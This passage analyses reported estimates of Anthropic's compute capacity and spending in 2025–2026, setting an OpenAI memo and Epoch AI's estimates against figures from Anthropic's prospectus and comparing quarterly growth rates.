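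The evidence on Anthropic was weaker. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, over 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was just over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year, which would reconcile the two percentages.

Epoch AI also cited reports that Anthropic's spending on computing would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. Anthropic's prospectus later gave $8.95 billion for the half-year, almost exactly the reported total. The quarterly split was less accurate, since Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing implies about $3.4 billion and then $5.6 billion, a rise of roughly 64%. A forecaster who annualised the reported doubling would have projected 16-fold growth in a year, compared with about sevenfold from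 the 64% rise. In the third quarter, spending rose 77% to $9.86 billion.
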